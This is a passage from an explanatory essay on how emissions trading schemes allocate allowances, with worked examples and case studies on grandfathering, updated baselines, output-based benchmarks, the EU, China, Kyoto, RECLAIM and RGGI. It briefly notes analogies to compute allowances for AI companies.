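Cuts of 31.5 tonnes would leave A and B emitting 168.5 tonnes, but only 140 allowances exist. The firms bid against each other, and the price rises until the net cost of emitting a tonne, after subtracting the value of the future allowances it earns, is back to 45. Each firm hopes to gain a larger share of the allowances by emitting more, but the total does not grow.

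The table compares this outcome with one in which firms can buy any number of allowances or credits from outside at a price of 45. The figures again use s = 0.5 and β = 0.95.

| | Allowance price | Net cost of emitting | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total, old base period | 45 | 45 | 140 |
| Fixed total, one update, p′ = 45 | 66.4 | 45 | 140 |
| Fixed total, update every year | 85.7 | 45 | 140 |
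| Unlimited supply at 45, with updating | 45 | 23.6 | 168.5 |

When updating happens every year, an allowance used now earns half an allowance next year, which earns a quarter the year after, and so on. The price therefore includes a whole series of later savings:

p = c₀ + βs·c₁ + (βs)²·c₂ + …

where c₀, c₁ and c₂ are the marginal costs of abatement this year, next year and the year after. If that cost stays at 45, the sum is 45/(1 − βs), or 85.7. Neuhoff and colleagues assume instead that allowance prices rise at the rate at which firms discount the future. The price is then 1/(1 − s) times the marginal cost, or 90.

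*On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Lange and Böhringer, 2003) found that in a closed market, where the allowance price depends on the firms themselves, allocation proportional to earlier emissions can be efficient, but only if all firms face the same rule. Suppose A expects half an allowance next year for each tonne it emits, while B's allocation is fixed. If next year's allowance price, p′, is 45, this year's price settles at 61, A cuts 39.7 tonnes and B cuts 20.3. The total cut is still 60 tonnes, but it costs about 1,407 instead of 1,350, because B makes expensive cuts while A leaves cheaper ones undone. The EU's national allocation plans risked this kind of waste, because firms in different countries traded in one market with different expectations about the next allocation.

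A large free share also puts efficiency at risk. Rosendahl (2008), in *Incentives and prices in an emissions trading scheme with updating*, showed that the allowance price always exceeds the marginal cost of abatement under updating. His simulations suggested that it would probably be several times higher unless the government auctioned a significant share of the allowances. The same happens in the two-firm market. If the regulator gives away all 140 allowances each year in proportion to the previous year's emissions, s is 1 and the price is 45/0.05, or 900. Rosendahl also found that the least-cost outcome may become impossible if marginal abatement costs grow too fast. With s = 1 and β = 0.95, the series above has no finite sum if those costs grow by more than about 5.3 per cent a year.

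Such a price is a poor guide to the cost of climate policy. Ministers who see allowances trading at 85.7 might conclude that industry is paying that much to cut a tonne, when it is paying 45. They might then loosen the next cap to help industry.

If firms can bank allowances for next year, and only this year's emissions earn extra allowances, emitting costs less this year than next. Firms therefore bank fewer allowances and postpone some cuts, even if total emissions over the two years stay the same.

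### When the total can grow

Lange and Böhringer reached a different result for a small open market, where outside trade sets the allowance price. In such a market, the efficient allocation must not depend on anything a firm does in the earlier period, because updating weakens the incentive to cut emissions and the price cannot rise to restore it, as in the last row of the table.

Neuhoff and colleagues simulated the effect of updating baselines on British power stations, giving each station 0.7 allowances in the next period for each tonne it emitted. They fixed allowance prices at €10 for 2005–2007, €15 for 2008–2017 and €20 after that. Updating halved the scheme's effect on emissions and kept more old coal plants running. With 0.35 allowances per tonne, the reduction in the scheme's effect was about half as large. They considered 0.7 to be at the high end. The simulation also held prices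 fixed, whereas under a firm cap the price would rise to keep emissions within the cap. However, the EU's total was not completely fixed, because firms could use some credits from projects abroad.

The cap can also grow because the regulator calculates it from updated baselines. Suppose each period's cap is 90 per cent of the previous period's emissions and firms always use all their allowances. If they emit 10 extra tonnes in the first base period, the next cap is 9 tonnes too high, the one after that 8.1, and so on, which adds up to 90 extra allowances over time. A single firm may have little reason to inflate its emissions for this purpose, but an industry that expects the rule to continue gains from resisting early cuts.

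### Sulphur dioxide: old fuel records and a fixed total

The American Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, based its baselines on years that had already passed, so power plant owners could not raise them by burning more coal. Section 7651a of the U.S. Code defines a plant's baseline as its average annual fuel use in 1985, 1986 and 1987, measured by heat content, as recorded by the Department of Energy. The law allowed adjustments for accidents that caused long outages, and let the regulator leave out shutdowns of four months or more. It also set a deadline of 31 December 1991 for correcting factual errors in the data, and barred owners from challenging those corrections in court.

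The main formula multiplied this fuel use by a standard emission rate. In the first phase, which began in 1995 and covered the largest and dirtiest plants, the rate was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units. It fell to 1.2 pounds for most large plants in 2000. A generating unit that had burned 20 trillion British thermal units a year would receive 25,000 allowances a year in the first phase and 12,000 a year from 2000, with each allowance covering one short ton. The formula did not use the unit's own past emissions, so a plant that had burned especially dirty coal received no extra allowances.

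The past emission rate mattered for units that joined the first phase as substitutes for others. Section 7651c of the U.S. Code calculates their past tonnage from the lower of their actual and legally allowed emission rates in 1985, so a unit could not gain by having exceeded its limit. Optional entry still created surplus allowances, because owners had most reason to enrol units that needed fewer allowances than they would receive. Neuhoff and colleagues estimate the extra supply for other plants at 2–3 per cent.

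The first phase still had a large surplus. The regulator allocated 5.55 million allowances for 1995 under the basic rules, and additions such as bonuses for emission-control equipment and allowances for substitute units brought the total to 8.74 million. Plants emitted about 5.3 million tons, leaving about 39 per cent of the allowances unused. Much of this surplus came from real reductions, helped by cheap low-sulphur coal from the western states, and firms banked it for the stricter second phase. A fixed limit, set at 8.95 million allowances a year from 2010, kept generous treatment of particular plants from permanently raising the total.

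### Los Angeles: letting firms choose their best year

The Los Angeles scheme, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM), had a similar share of unused allowances in its first year, but for a less reassuring reason. The South Coast Air Quality Management District (AQMD), the region's air pollution agency, opened the scheme in 1994. It covered nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and sulphur oxides. More than 350 facilities took part in the nitrogen oxides market, where allowances were called trading credits.

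According to South Coast AQMD's *RECLAIM* (2007), the agency let each facility choose a peak year as the basis for its 1994 and 2000 allocations. Facilities could also add credits they already held under older rules and correct their past emission reports to obtain more allowances. Facilities left 37 per cent of their allowances unused in the first year and 28 per cent in the second.

The agency had intended some surplus because Southern California was coming out of a recession, and a baseline from the worst years would have locked in low production. Allocations shrank each year, and the agency expected them to fall to the level of actual emissions after five or six years. It did not expect the initial surplus to be so large.

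The US Environmental Protection Agency's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002) compared forecast allowance prices with actual ones. Before the market launched, models had predicted that the price would rise from $577 a ton in 1994 to $11,257 in 1999. The average price in 1999 for that year's nitrogen oxides allowances was only $1,827. Many facilities found it easier to buy allowances at the end of the year than to install equipment. The allowances were valid for only one year, so facilities could not save the early surplus for later.

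In 2000 allocations finally approached emissions, and California's electricity crisis made power stations in the region run much harder. South Coast AQMD (2001) reports that power stations held about 14 per cent of the year's allocations but bought 67 per cent of the nitrogen oxides allowances expiring that December that were sold at a stated price. The price of allowances for 2000 rose from an average of $4,284 a ton in 1999 trades to more than $45,000 in 2000. An audit by South Coast AQMD (2002) found that emissions had exceeded allocations by more than 5 per cent. In May 2001 the agency separated the power stations from the rest of the market and ordered them to plan for emission controls.

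The generous baseline partly explains why facilities were unprepared, but the electricity crisis accounts for much of the spike's size. Some power companies had also cancelled orders for control equipment because they expected to sell their plants. The agency thinks RECLAIM made this delay easier but did not necessarily cause it. However, the rule that RECLAIM replaced would have required the equipment by 2000. The facilities' nitrogen oxides emissions still fell by 62 per cent between 1994 and 2005. The agency later suggested basing allocations on a five-year average of activity instead of the highest year, or setting them closer to actual emissions and keeping a reserve for facilities that could prove they were busier.

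### Kyoto: a base year before a collapse

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied a version of grandfathering to whole countries. Each industrialised country with a target received an emissions budget for the five years 2008–2012. The budget was an agreed percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990, multiplied by five. The percentage was 92 per cent for the EU as a whole, 100 per cent for Russia and Ukraine, and 108 per cent for Australia. Countries could sell the part of the budget they did not need.

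Russia and Ukraine ended up with a surplus without inflating their data. Heavy industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and emissions in both countries were already far below 1990 levels when negotiators met in Kyoto. Russia received a budget of about 16.6 billion tonnes and emitted about 11 billion. Ukraine received 4.6 billion and emitted about 2 billion. Together they had roughly 8 billion tonnes to spare, almost none of it the result of climate policy. The surplus could raise global emissions only if other countries bought it and emitted more, and the United States, potentially the largest buyer, had withdrawn in 2001. Russia might also not have supported the treaty if its target had been tighter, and its ratification brought the treaty into force.

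Australia gained from the way its baseline was defined. Under Article 3.7 of the Protocol, a country whose land-use change and forestry had been a net source of emissions in 1990 included emissions from land-use change in its base year. Australian farmers had been clearing a great deal of woodland, so this rule added roughly 130 million tonnes to the country's baseline, bringing it to about 548 million. Australia's target of 108 per cent then allowed about 592 million tonnes a year. Clearing emissions later fell to about 50 million tonnes, which left room for all other emissions to grow by about 30 per cent.

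In 2012 governments meeting in Doha tried to prevent a second surplus on this scale. Their amendment set new budgets for 2013–2020 and cancelled any part of a country's budget above eight times its average annual emissions in 2008–2010. Ukraine's new target was 76 per cent of its 1990 emissions, or about 700 million tonnes a year. It was emitting about 400 million, and the limit removed the difference. The limit did not affect Russia, which took no target for the second period. The amendment also restricted the use and sale of surplus from the first period. Because 2008–2010 had already passed, no country could raise its emissions to gain from the new limit. However, a government that expects another reset has a reason to put off cuts.

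### Compensation and fairness

A scheme often needs the support of those whose emissions it will limit, and Russia's role in the Kyoto treaty is an extreme case. Neuhoff and colleagues describe the share of free allowances as the result of political bargaining for power companies' support. EU governments could auction no more than 5 per cent of their allowances in the first phase and 10 per cent in the second. At prices above €20 a tonne, a year's allowances were worth more than €40 billion, so the choice of baseline decided who received a very large sum.

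Companies also have a claim to compensation for sunk investment. The owner of a coal plant may have built it lawfully when emissions were free, and cannot get the money back when a cap makes it less profitable. Free allowances based on emissions in a period that has already ended can cover the loss without encouraging the owner to emit more.

Free allowances can easily more than make up for a company's losses under the scheme. A power company could sell an allowance it received for free, so it includes the allowance's value in the price of electricity. Neuhoff and colleagues cite an American estimate that generators needed only 20.5 per cent of allowances for free to make up for their higher costs. In their own simulation for Britain, higher electricity prices roughly compensated generators even if they had to buy every allowance at auction, so free allowances became a windfall profit. A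 steelmaker competing with imports from countries without a carbon price is less able to pass on its costs, so it has a stronger claim to free allowances.

Updating does not necessarily remove the windfall. In *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering*, Rosendahl and Storrøsten found that when no allowances are auctioned, existing firms receive free allowances of the same total value for their pre-scheme emissions whether or not the regulator later updates the baseline. In the two-firm market, 140 free allowances every year at a price of 45 each have a present value of 126,000 with β = 0.95. If the regulator updates in full, the first 140 allowances are worth 900 each, for the same total. From then on, each tonne costs 900 to emit but earns a future allowance with a present value of 855, so the firms pay the usual net cost of 45.

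The main fairness objection to grandfathering is that it rewards past pollution. If two firms have the same output, but one invested early in cleaner equipment and emits 60 tonnes while the other emits 140, they receive 42 and 98 allowances with γ = 0.7. At a price of 45, the dirtier firm receives allowances worth 2,520 more each year, and a new competitor may receive nothing. Grandfathered compute allowances would likewise favour the firms that had already used the most compute. An early base year can protect firms that cut emissions after it, but not those that invested before it.

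Bornstein and Bedi also argue that grandfathering encourages less investment in efficient technology than benchmarking does. This should not happen in a competitive market with a permanently fixed baseline, because each tonne a firm saves is still worth the full allowance price. The criticism is stronger where firms expect the baseline to be updated, since a cleaner plant would then reduce their next allocation.

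## Baselines tied to output

A regulator can avoid rewarding past pollution by allocating free allowances according to what firms produce, using a benchmark, or standard emission rate:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

For a steelmaker, output is tonnes of steel, and the benchmark might be the average emissions per tonne at the cleanest steelworks. The assistance factor lets the regulator raise or lower the allocation for some firms. It can be 1 for everyone. Bornstein and Bedi, who propose a similar formula for AI companies, say a regulator might instead set it above 1 for firms that use clean energy and below 1 for firms that burn fossil fuels.

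Suppose a new plant and an old plant each make 100,000 tonnes of the same product a year. The new plant emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product and the old one emits 1.2. The table compares grandfathering at γ = 0.9 with a benchmark of 0.9 and an assistance factor of 1, before either plant cuts its emissions.

| | New plant | Old plant |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 80,000 | 120,000 |
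| Allowances under the benchmark | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Surplus or shortage | +10,000 | −30,000 |
| Allowances under grandfathering | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| Surplus or shortage | −8,000 | −12,000 |

Both methods issue 180,000 allowances, but the benchmark gives the new plant 18,000 that the other method would give the old one. At a price of 45, those allowances are worth 810,000.

Either plant can save 450,000 a year by cutting its emissions by 0.1 tonnes per tonne of product. This does not reduce its allocation, whereas it would if the regulator updated a grandfathered baseline. If the regulator calculates the benchmark from the cleanest plants, one of those plants loses a little by improving, because its lower emissions reduce the next benchmark, but this hardly matters in an industry with hundreds of plants.

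### Why the formula subsidises production

If the regulator keeps updating the output figure, the formula also subsidizes production. At a price of 45, the old plant needs allowances worth 54 to make one more tonne of product, but it receives 0.9 allowances for that tonne, worth 40.5, so its net cost is 13.5. The new plant needs allowances worth 36 and receives the same 40.5, so it gains 4.5. If the government auctioned the allowances, the old plant would pay the full 54 and the new plant the full 36.

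With an assistance factor of 1, a firm's profit is

profit = Pq − k(m)q − p(mq − Bq)

where

- P is the price of the product and q is the firm's output;
- m is emissions per unit of output, known as emissions intensity;
- k(m) is the cost of making one unit, which rises as the firm lowers m;
- p is the allowance price and B is the benchmark.

In a competitive market, the firm's choice of intensity and output leads to two conditions:

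−k′(m) = p

P = k(m) + pm − pB

The first condition, which also holds under an auction, sets the cost of cutting one more tonne equal to the allowance price. The second includes a subsidy of pB per unit of output, which an auction would not provide. In *Rebating Environmental Policy Revenues*, Fischer therefore describes output-based allocation as a tax on emissions combined with a subsidy to output.

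The subsidy gives customers less reason to economise on the product. Suppose the old plant's costs determine the market price. An auction raises the price of the product by 54, but the benchmark raises it by only 13.5. A builder who could do without a tonne of the product at an extra cost of 30 would do so under the auction but not under the benchmark. Doing so would avoid 1.2 tonnes of emissions at a cost of 25 per tonne of emissions, while the plants spend up to 45 per tonne on their own cuts.

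Fischer and Fox (2005), in *Output-Based Allocation of Emissions Permits for Mitigating Tax and Trade Interactions*, modelled how output-based allocation holds down price increases and shifts effort from conservation towards lower energy intensity. The subsidy can still be useful because taxes on wages and profits already discourage production, and a carbon price discourages it further by making goods more expensive. It can also help when foreign competitors pay no carbon price.

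### Dividing a fixed total or letting it grow

Suppose the regulator has fixed the total for the two plants at 162,000 allowances. Each plant claims 90,000 under the benchmark, or 180,000 in all, so the regulator multiplies both claims by a correction factor of 0.9, and each plant receives 81,000. If the new plant then raises its output by 20 per cent, the claims add up to 198,000 and the correction factor falls to about 0.82. The new plant now receives about 88,400 allowances and the old one about 73,600. Because the total is still 162,000, the new plant has gained at the old plant's expense.

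Without a fixed total, the regulator gives each plant all the allowances its output entitles it to. The new plant's growth then raises the total number of allowances from 180,000 to 198,000 without reducing the old plant's allocation. China's national market works this way, and Australia's Safeguard Mechanism also calculates baselines from output.

In an open scheme of this kind, a stricter benchmark may not reduce the total. Suppose the regulator tightens the benchmark by 10 per cent, from 0.9 to 0.81, while both plants raise their output by 20 per cent, to 120,000 tonnes each. The regulator now issues 240,000 × 0.81 = 194,400 allowances, which is 8 per cent more than before. If the benchmark falls by a fraction t and output grows by a fraction g, the total changes by

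(1 − t)(1 + g) − 1

If the regulator cuts the benchmark by a fraction t = 0.1 and output grows by a fraction g = 0.2, the number of allowances rises by 8 per cent. Output growth of t/(1 − t), here about 11 per cent, is enough to cancel the cut. Small differences also build up over time. If the benchmark falls by 1 per cent a year and output grows by 3 per cent a year, the regulator will be issuing about 22 per cent more allowances after ten years.

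### The EU's benchmarks for 2026–2030

The EU uses benchmarks within a fixed cap. The law reserves 57 per cent of allowances for auction, which limits how many industry can receive for free. If plants' claims exceed that limit, a correction factor reduces their free allocations, except for the cleanest 10 per cent of plants under each benchmark. The factor was 94.27 per cent for 2013 and 78.01 per cent for 2020, according to López Hernández's *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. It was 100 per cent in 2021–2025, meaning no reduction, and the Commission has set it at 100 per cent again for 2026–2030, according to Europalov's *Kvotedirektivet om handel med CO2* (2026), a Norwegian summary of EU law.

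The EU formula starts from a plant's past output. Officials adjust the allocation only if the plant's average output over two years has risen or fallen by at least 15 per cent. The subsidy to output therefore arrives late and in steps. A plant that grows by 10 per cent receives no extra allowances, and an owner whose plant's output has fallen by 14 per cent has a good reason to prevent a further fall.

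The benchmarks change every five years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) contains the 54 values for 2026–2030. For each, the Commission compared the average emissions of the cleanest 10 per cent of plants in 2021–2022 with the original benchmark from 2007–2008. It then extended that 14-year trend to 20 years.

For grey cement clinker, the main ingredient of ordinary cement, the published figures imply an original benchmark of 0.766 allowances per tonne. The cleanest plants emitted 0.689 tonnes per tonne of clinker in 2021–2022, 10 per cent below that benchmark. Over 20 years, the same trend would lower the benchmark by 14.4 per cent, to 0.656.

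Cement also shows that an assistance factor can matter more than the benchmark. The EU is phasing in the carbon border adjustment mechanism, a charge on the carbon content of imports, and withdrawing free allowances from the industries the charge protects. Under current law, these industries receive 97.5 per cent of their benchmark allocation in 2026, 51.5 per cent in 2030 and nothing from 2034. A plant that makes a million tonnes of clinker a year would receive about 640,000 free allowances in 2026 and 338,000 in 2030.

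The law also requires every benchmark to fall by at least 6 per cent and at most 50 per cent over the 20 years. The upper limit made a large difference to the heat and fuel benchmarks, which apply where a product has no benchmark of its own. The new heat benchmark is 31.2 tonnes per terajoule, more than four times the 7.2 tonnes emitted by the cleanest 10 per cent of plants. Even so, López Hernández reports that the heat and fuel benchmarks fell by 34 per cent from their 2021–2025 values.

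The most disputed part of the calculation was how to treat electricity. A factory that replaces a gas furnace with an electric one no longer emits much on site, but its indirect emissions, which come from the power station supplying it, may rise. Suppose the cleanest plants emit 0.2 tonnes per tonne of product on site and another 0.5 indirectly. The benchmark is 0.7 tonnes if the Commission counts both. If it counts only on-site emissions, electrification lowers the benchmark for every plant, including those that still burn gas.

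The Commission counted both for 14 product benchmarks, including those for refineries, ammonia, hydrogen and steel from electric furnaces. It estimated in *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation* that the resulting higher benchmarks would have a financial effect of around €4 billion over 2026–2030. Free allocation still fell by more than 16 per cent on average in 2026 compared with 2021, according to López Hernández. The €4 billion is therefore not an increase over what industry received in the previous period.

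Carbon Market Watch, an environmental group, objected in *Implementing act updating benchmark values for free allocation of emission allowances* (2026) that some factories could be subsidized twice for the emissions from generating their electricity. Factories do not surrender allowances for these emissions but pay for them through their electricity bills, and some governments already compensate them for that cost. Free allowances for the same emissions would be a second subsidy. The group also noted that free allowances in 2024 were worth more than €32 billion, which governments could otherwise have raised at auction.

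Industry and several governments wanted more free allowances. Member states approved the benchmarks on 15 June 2026 by 17 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Makuch (2026) reported in *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions* that the Commission had promised in return to review its method and give industry more free allowances.

In July the Commission proposed raising the heat and fuel benchmarks enough to use up the room left under the limit on free allocation. The European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026) put that room at around 80 million allowances. By 13 November negotiators had provisionally agreed on about 120 million allowances, worth more than €10 billion, and on separate fuel benchmarks for industries such as ceramics. According to EUbusiness' *EU institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances* (2026), Parliament and the member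 states still had to endorse the deal.

The negotiators intended the deal to add free allowances without triggering the correction factor. The deal concerns the share of allowances that industry receives for free, so it does not by itself raise the EU's cap. In a scheme without a fixed total, the same increase in the benchmarks would have allowed more emissions.

### The case for an open total

A government may leave the total number of allowances open because it cannot predict growth. Suppose the two plants would emit an average of 1 tonne per tonne of product without a scheme. The regulator expects them to make 200,000 tonnes of product and wants to cut emissions by 10 per cent. It can fix the cap at 180,000 allowances, or it can set a benchmark of 0.9 allowances per tonne of product and leave the total open.

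| Actual output | Emissions without a scheme | Cut needed under the fixed cap | Allowances under the benchmark | Cut needed under the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 160,000 | None | 144,000 | 10% |
| 200,000 | 200,000 | 10% | 180,000 | 10% |
| 240,000 | 240,000 | 25% | 216,000 | 10% |

The benchmark always requires the same effort per tonne of product. In a boom it spares firms a sudden rise in costs, and in a slump it prevents the surplus of allowances that a fixed cap would create. This is an advantage in a fast-growing economy, where a five-year forecast of output can easily be wrong by 20 per cent. But it moves the uncertainty from costs to emissions, which could be anywhere between 144,000 and 216,000 tonnes. Cleaner production does not make up for the extra tonnes of a gas that accumulates in the atmosphere.

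A fixed cap with a price floor and ceiling also gives firms some protection from bad forecasts, and it does so without subsidising output.

The other argument, made by Bornstein and Bedi, is that leaving output uncapped reduces the risk of carbon leakage. Leakage occurs when carbon costs drive a steelworks, for example, to a country without a carbon price, where its emissions continue. In the two-plant example, making one more tonne at the old plant costs 13.5 in allowances, compared with 54 under an auction, so the firm has less reason to move. Grandfathered allowances give a firm no reason to stay if it keeps them after moving abroad.

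However, a regulator can reward domestic production within a fixed cap by allocating allowances according to output, as the EU does. The correction factor weakens this reward if claims exceed the limit. The relocation argument therefore supports output-based allocation more than it supports an open total.

### China's intensity-based market

China's national market is the world's largest by emissions. It opened in July 2021 with power stations, and in 2025 the government added steel, cement and aluminium smelting. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026) that the market covers 3,680 large emitters and about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 65 per cent of the national total. A 1 per cent rise in output, with benchmarks and intensity unchanged, would therefore add about 83 million allowances a year,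 slightly more than the EU's surplus in 2005.

The environment ministry gives allowances away. The government's work plan for the three new industries, *全国碳排放权交易市场覆盖钢铁、水泥、铝冶炼行业工作方案*, gave each plant allowances equal to its verified emissions for 2024, so no plant had a surplus or a shortage. The main aims for that year were to improve the data and let companies learn the rules. For 2025 and 2026, the plan ties allowances to output and emissions intensity. Cleaner plants are to have a surplus and dirtier ones a shortage, with each industry as a whole roughly in balance. This moves money from dirtier plants to cleaner ones but requires little overall reduction in each industry's emissions.

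The benchmark for power stations has also moved slowly. The coal industry news site Sxcoal reported in *China tightens carbon market rules, cuts free quotas for power sector* that a July 2026 draft would cut it by 0.35 per cent for 2025. Output growth of slightly more than 0.35 per cent would cancel that cut. Sxcoal called the draft a tightening, whereas Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 6 August 2026* (2026) called it an easing. The ministry's final plan in September kept allocating free allowances by emissions intensity and left the method for heavy industry unchanged for 2026, according to Lexis China's *MEE Releases Allowance Allocation Plan for National Carbon Market* (2026).

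The ministry says the scheme encourages companies with cleaner technology to produce more, and that companies closed about 200 small, outdated generating units in three years, according to SMM's *Ministry of Ecology and Environment Releases National Carbon Market Development Report* (2026). The ministry also says that about 1,100 companies earned a total of 36 billion yuan from cutting emissions in 2021–2025. One would expect these results from a benchmark that rewards efficient plants, but the published summaries give no estimate of how many units would have closed anyway.

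In 2025 China's State Council, or cabinet, announced a gradual shift from an intensity-based market, which has no fixed total, to cap-and-trade. S&P Global saw more detailed, unpublished government guidance that called for an absolute cap to be the foundation of the market by 2030, with some allowances auctioned.

As of late October 2026, China had not yet switched to total caps. The Korean journalist 최 reported in *中 탄소배출권 거래량 10억t 돌파, 2027년 유화분야로 확대* that the government would apply them first to industries with fairly stable emissions and would gradually sell a larger share of allowances. Starting with those industries makes sense because a forecasting error is less likely to leave them with a large surplus or a severe shortage. *H1 2026 China ETS Supply, Demand & Price Update* (2026), a forecast from the financial data company LSEG, expected some industries, but not all, to switch from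 2027. 최 also reported an allowance price of 98.11 yuan (about €12), more than double the price at the market's launch.

China's new five-year plan sets another intensity target, a fall of around 3 per cent in emissions per unit of product in the national carbon market, according to Xinhua's *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes* (2026). If output from the same plants grew by more than about 3.1 per cent over the period, China could meet this target while their total emissions rose.

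## Surplus allowances, reserves and offset credits

A cap fixes how many allowances a regulator issues for a year, but firms can often emit more than that in the year itself. They may have banked allowances from earlier years, and the rules may let them use offset credits, which reward reductions outside the cap. The regulator may also hold allowances back in a reserve or release them from it. The limit on a year's emissions is therefore

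available supply = new allowances + banked allowances + offset credits ± reserve movements

Firms carry whatever they do not use into the next year's bank. Suppose that in the two-firm market the cap falls from 140 to 120 over three years, the firms may use 10 offset credits a year, and the regulator moves 12 allowances into a reserve in the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
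| New allowances (the cap) | 140 | 130 | 120 |
| Banked allowances | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Offset credits | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reserve movement | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| Available supply | 150 | 148 | 150 |
| Emissions | 130 | 128 | 145 |
| Left over | 20 | 20 | 5 |

In year 3 the firms emit 145 tonnes under a cap of 120, and both comply with the law. Banking only moves emissions from one year to another, so on its own it could not raise their three-year total above 390 tonnes, the sum of the caps. They emit 403 tonnes over the three years because they use 30 credits, while 12 allowances go into the reserve and 5 are left over.

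Banking gives firms a reason to cut early if they expect the price to rise. It also carries the effects of an overly generous cap into later years. If firms had been able to bank the EU's first-phase surplus, it would have loosened the next caps too.

### A cap far above emissions in the north-eastern United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) has capped carbon dioxide from power plants in a group of north-eastern American states since 2009. It counts emissions in short tons of about 907 kilograms. According to Ramseur (2015), *The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative*, a report for Congress, the states chose the first cap in 2005. They set it at 188 million tons, about 4 per cent above average emissions in 2000–2002, because they expected emissions to grow to roughly that level by 2009. They planned to keep the cap there for several years and then lower it by 10 per cent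 by 2019.

Emissions instead fell by 36 per cent between 2005 and 2011. Electricity sales fell by only 5 per cent over the same period, so the recession cannot have been the main cause. Power companies were burning much less coal and oil, whose share of the states' electricity generation fell from 33 per cent in 2005 to 10 per cent in 2013. According to Ramseur, the first cap never forced a power plant to cut emissions or buy credits.

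New Jersey left the scheme at the end of 2011. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative* (2015) gives the cap for the remaining nine states as 165 million tons. Those states emitted only 92 million tons in 2012, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, and allowances sold for close to the minimum auction price of $1.93. The states responded by cutting the cap by 45 per cent, to 91 million tons for 2014.

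This brought new allowances into line with emissions, but firms still had the allowances they had banked. Rather than cancel these at the expense of firms that had paid for them, the states issued fewer new ones. RGGI's *Second Control Period Interim Adjustment for Banked Allowances Announcement* (2014) sets out the calculation. Firms held 57.4 million spare allowances from 2009–2011, which the states subtracted from the caps for 2014–2020. The states took another 82.1 million, left over from 2012 and 2013, off the caps for 2015–2020. The two deductions reduced the number of new allowances for 2015 from 88.7 million to 66.8 million.

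The base caps for 2014–2020 totaled 591 million tons. After the deductions, the states planned to issue about 452 million allowances, which together with the 139.5 million already banked would also total about 591 million. The deductions therefore kept the old surplus from adding to the new caps without taking allowances from the firms that held them.

By 2021 another surplus had built up, and the states announced a third deduction, of 95.5 million allowances spread over 2021–2025 (RGGI, 2021). RGGI later put the total at 86.8 million. The yearly deduction shrank in 2024, after Virginia left the scheme.

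In their latest review, completed in July 2025, the states broke with this practice and will make no deduction for spare allowances. According to RGGI, firms held about 67 million of them that month. The new cap starts at 69.8 million tons in 2027, compared with 75.7 million under the old rules. It falls by about 8.5 million tons a year until 2033, then by 2.4 million a year until 2037. These figures exclude Virginia, which rejoined in July 2026.

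The states also enlarged the reserve they use to restrain prices. From 2027 they can sell about 11.75 million extra allowances a year once the auction price reaches $19.50, and the same number again at $29.25. Both trigger prices rise by 7 per cent a year. By 2037 the cap will be about 9 million tons, so selling all of that year's reserve would raise the supply of allowances to about 32.5 million. That would be 60 per cent below the 2025 cap, compared with 89 per cent without the reserve.

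Traders noticed the difference between the cap and the supply. The price-reporting agency Argus found that allowances lost nearly 9 per cent of their value on the day the states announced the tighter cap. Market participants attributed the fall to the untouched bank and the second reserve. The price recovered part of the loss soon afterwards.

The review did tighten other parts of the supply. The minimum auction price rises to $9 in 2027 and by 7 per cent a year after that, and the states promise to withdraw any allowances left unsold at auction. They will also stop awarding offset credits, which is a small change because only one developer had ever earned any, for 53,506 tons.

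### The EU's Market Stability Reserve

RGGI's states negotiated each deduction separately. The EU instead adjusts its supply of allowances every year by formula, through the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) shows how the formula works.

Each spring the Commission works out how many allowances were in circulation at the end of the previous year. It adds the allowances banked from 2008–2012, those issued since then and the international credits that firms have used, then subtracts verified emissions and a small number of cancelled allowances. It excludes allowances held in the reserve. At the end of 2025, supply was 20,593 million and demand was 19,569 million, leaving a surplus of 1,023 million.

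The size of this surplus determines how many allowances governments auction over the 12 months from 1 September:

| Allowances in circulation | Change in auctions over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Below 400 million | Add 100 million from the reserve |
| 400–833 million | None |
| 833–1,096 million | Withhold the amount above 833 million |
| Above 1,096 million | Withhold 24% of all allowances in circulation |

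The rule in the third row prevents a sudden jump in the number of allowances taken out of the auctions. If the 24 per cent rate applied to any surplus above 833 million, that number would jump from zero to 200 million as soon as the surplus passed 833 million. At a surplus of 1,096 million, the third-row rule and the 24 per cent rate take out almost the same number, about 263 million.

The surplus at the end of 2024 was 1,148 million allowances, so the Commission applied the 24 per cent rate and set the amount withheld at 275.5 million. A year later the surplus was 1,023.5 million, and the amount withheld fell to 190.5 million. Carbon Pulse, a carbon market news service, reported in *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) that this was the first time the surplus had dropped below a key threshold. The formula reduces the number of new allowances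 auctioned and does not remove any from firms' accounts.

If withheld allowances later return to the market, withholding them only delays their use. Since 2023, however, the EU has invalidated allowances in the reserve above a limit of 400 million. The reserve held 400 million at the start of 2025 and received another 269.7 million during the year. On 1 January 2026 it held 400 million again, so the rule had permanently removed the rest. The rule had already invalidated 3.2 billion allowances by the end of 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits* (2026). That is more than twice the EU's cap for 2024.

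### What happens to an extra tonne of abatement

If a government closes a coal plant early under a fixed cap, total emissions may not fall. The plant no longer needs its allowances, so other firms can use them, now or later. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing emissions down in one place makes them rise in another.

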